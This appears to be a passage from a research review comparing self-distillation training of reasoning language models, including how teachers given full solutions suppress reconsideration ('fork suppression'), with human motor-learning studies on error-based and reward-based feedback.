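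These results seem to contradict SDPO's earlier gains in chemistry and programming. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions covered only six types of problem, and that the programming test reused its training problems. They trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested on different ones. When they trained on 128 problems or fewer, SDPO learned quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO even in training. A model can stop expressing doubt without much loss if it will only be used on the same few kinds of problem.

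### Fewer places to change course

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found a similar loss in five reasoning models. They trained each model with a self-teacher that saw full solutions, then tested the model on three sets of 30 competition problems. Average accuracy fell in all five. The smallest model dropped from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative loss of 17%, and the least affected fell from 61.2% to 60.4%.

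A separate comparison shows that the harm came from giving the teacher the solution, not from using a teacher. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when a larger model taught it without seeing the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same larger model could see the solution.

The loss appeared mainly when the models were allowed long answers. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because they reached an answer sooner. With 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the originals or did worse. An evaluation with a low token limit could therefore show an improvement in a model that had lost some of its ability to solve hard problems.

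Kaur and colleagues explain this by looking at forks, which are places in an answer where several next words are plausible and could lead to different lines of reasoning. They counted a place as a fork if the teacher gave no word a probability of 25% or more. Giving the teacher the full solution lowered the typical share of forks from about 8.3% to 3.5%, because the solution already indicated which line of reasoning to follow.

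Training passes the teacher's certainty on to the student. In one attempt that was heading for a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher, which had the solution, gave "wait" a log-ratio of −4.97, a probability about 144 times lower than the student gave it. Training on that signal teaches the student not to pause and reconsider when doing so could have saved the attempt. The teacher also discouraged such words in attempts that reached the right answer.

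Kaur and colleagues call this fork suppression, and they say they haven't shown it to be the main cause of the lost accuracy. Later work by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) supports the explanation. In *Steering the Teacher*, they adjusted the teacher's internal activity during training so that it encouraged reconsideration and stopped referring to the solution. The students then reconsidered about as often as the original model and scored higher than with ordinary self-distillation. They also stopped justifying steps by citing a reference they didn't have, another habit such teachers can pass on. Because the method changes both habits, the gain can't be attributed to reconsideration alone.

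Wang and colleagues measured a large AIME gain after SDPO training, which may seem to conflict with the findings above. One likely reason for the difference is that their standard version trained only on the answer that follows the model's reasoning, not on the reasoning itself. When they also trained on the reasoning, results got worse in mathematics and science but improved in tool use, where the reasoning is short and follows a fixed form. Kaur and colleagues likewise found almost no loss when they switched off long reasoning during training and turned it back on for the test (59.0%, against 59.1% for the original model).

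### Solutions and descriptions of faults

"Rich feedback" covers everything from a one-line error message to a worked solution, and these leave the teacher with very different amounts of doubt. Kim and colleagues measure how much the feedback c tells the teacher about the correct answer y* to a problem x:

information = H(y* | x) − H(y* | x, c)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. If eight approaches to a problem look equally good, the teacher has three bits of uncertainty. A full solution picks out one approach and removes all three bits. An error message that rules out four of the eight removes only one bit, so the teacher still has two bits of uncertainty and a reason to consider alternatives.

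This suggests that feedback that only describes a fault should do less harm on new problems. Some evidence supports this. Kaur and colleagues found that a teacher that saw only the final answer did much less damage than one that saw the full solution, although it gave smaller gains on short answers. Maniparambil and colleagues' critiques made "Wait" or "But" far more likely after a mistake than a reference solution did, so a critique can encourage words that a solution suppresses.

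However, the distinction between solutions and descriptions of faults isn't clear-cut. A final answer describes no fault, and the critiques that worked well in Kara and Ersoy's experiment corrected the first wrong step and then continued the solution. SDPO also uses the model's own successful attempts, which are solutions. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of faults alone, so their results are evidence against showing the teacher a solution, but training on error messages alone remains largely untested on unfamiliar problems.

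### Sensory errors and rewards in people

Studies of human movement can separate the two kinds of signal more cleanly. People reaching for something can learn from where their hand went, which shows which way to adjust, or only from whether the reach succeeded. Garibbo distinguishes these as error-based and reward-based learning in *What can deep reinforcement learning tell us about human motor learning*. The distinction resembles the one between instructive and evaluative feedback.

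Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, asked volunteers to move a robotic handle so that their hand, which they could not see, passed through a target 10 centimetres away. Over several hundred attempts, the researchers gradually rotated the cursor's movement relative to the hand's by up to 8 degrees. One group saw the cursor throughout and the target explode when they hit it, while another group saw only the explosion.

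The two groups learned the task about equally well. The group with the cursor changed direction by 7.63 degrees and the group without it by 7.49 degrees, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group without the cursor moved more variably, as one would expect of people who have to search for the right direction.

The two groups had learned different things. Izawa and Shadmehr asked people to point to where their right hand had just been. Those who had seen the cursor placed it 8.8 degrees to the left of its real position, while those who had seen only explosions still placed it correctly. The first group had changed their prediction of what their movements would do, while the second had changed only which movement they chose.

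In a second experiment, 27 volunteers trained on a target straight ahead and then reached for targets up to 30 degrees to either side, with neither cursor nor explosions. People who had learned with the cursor applied the correction broadly, while the effect of learning from reward faded faster with distance from the trained target. A third group of 11 people saw the cursor only briefly at the end of each reach. In this group, people whose sense of hand position had shifted more also tended to generalise more widely (correlation magnitude 0.68).

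The people who saw the cursor also saw the explosions, so the experiment doesn't compare pure error with pure reward. Izawa and Shadmehr estimated the two contributions by fitting a model to each person's movements. When the cursor was always visible, sensory errors accounted for 7.82 degrees of the learning and rewards for 0.26. When it was visible only briefly, errors accounted for 4.53 degrees and rewards for 3.33.

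So the more detailed signal generalised better in people but often worse in the reasoning models. One difference is that the volunteers learned how the cursor turns, which would still be true at the next target if the rotation applied there, while a worked solution is about one problem and the model won't have it for the next one.

Broad generalisation can also be a disadvantage when conditions change back. *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations* trained people on two opposite disturbances, with visual cues showing which was coming. Those who learned from sensory errors showed a pronounced after-effect, meaning they kept correcting after the disturbance had gone. Learning from reward left smaller after-effects, and only people who used it deliberately could switch between the two disturbances in time.
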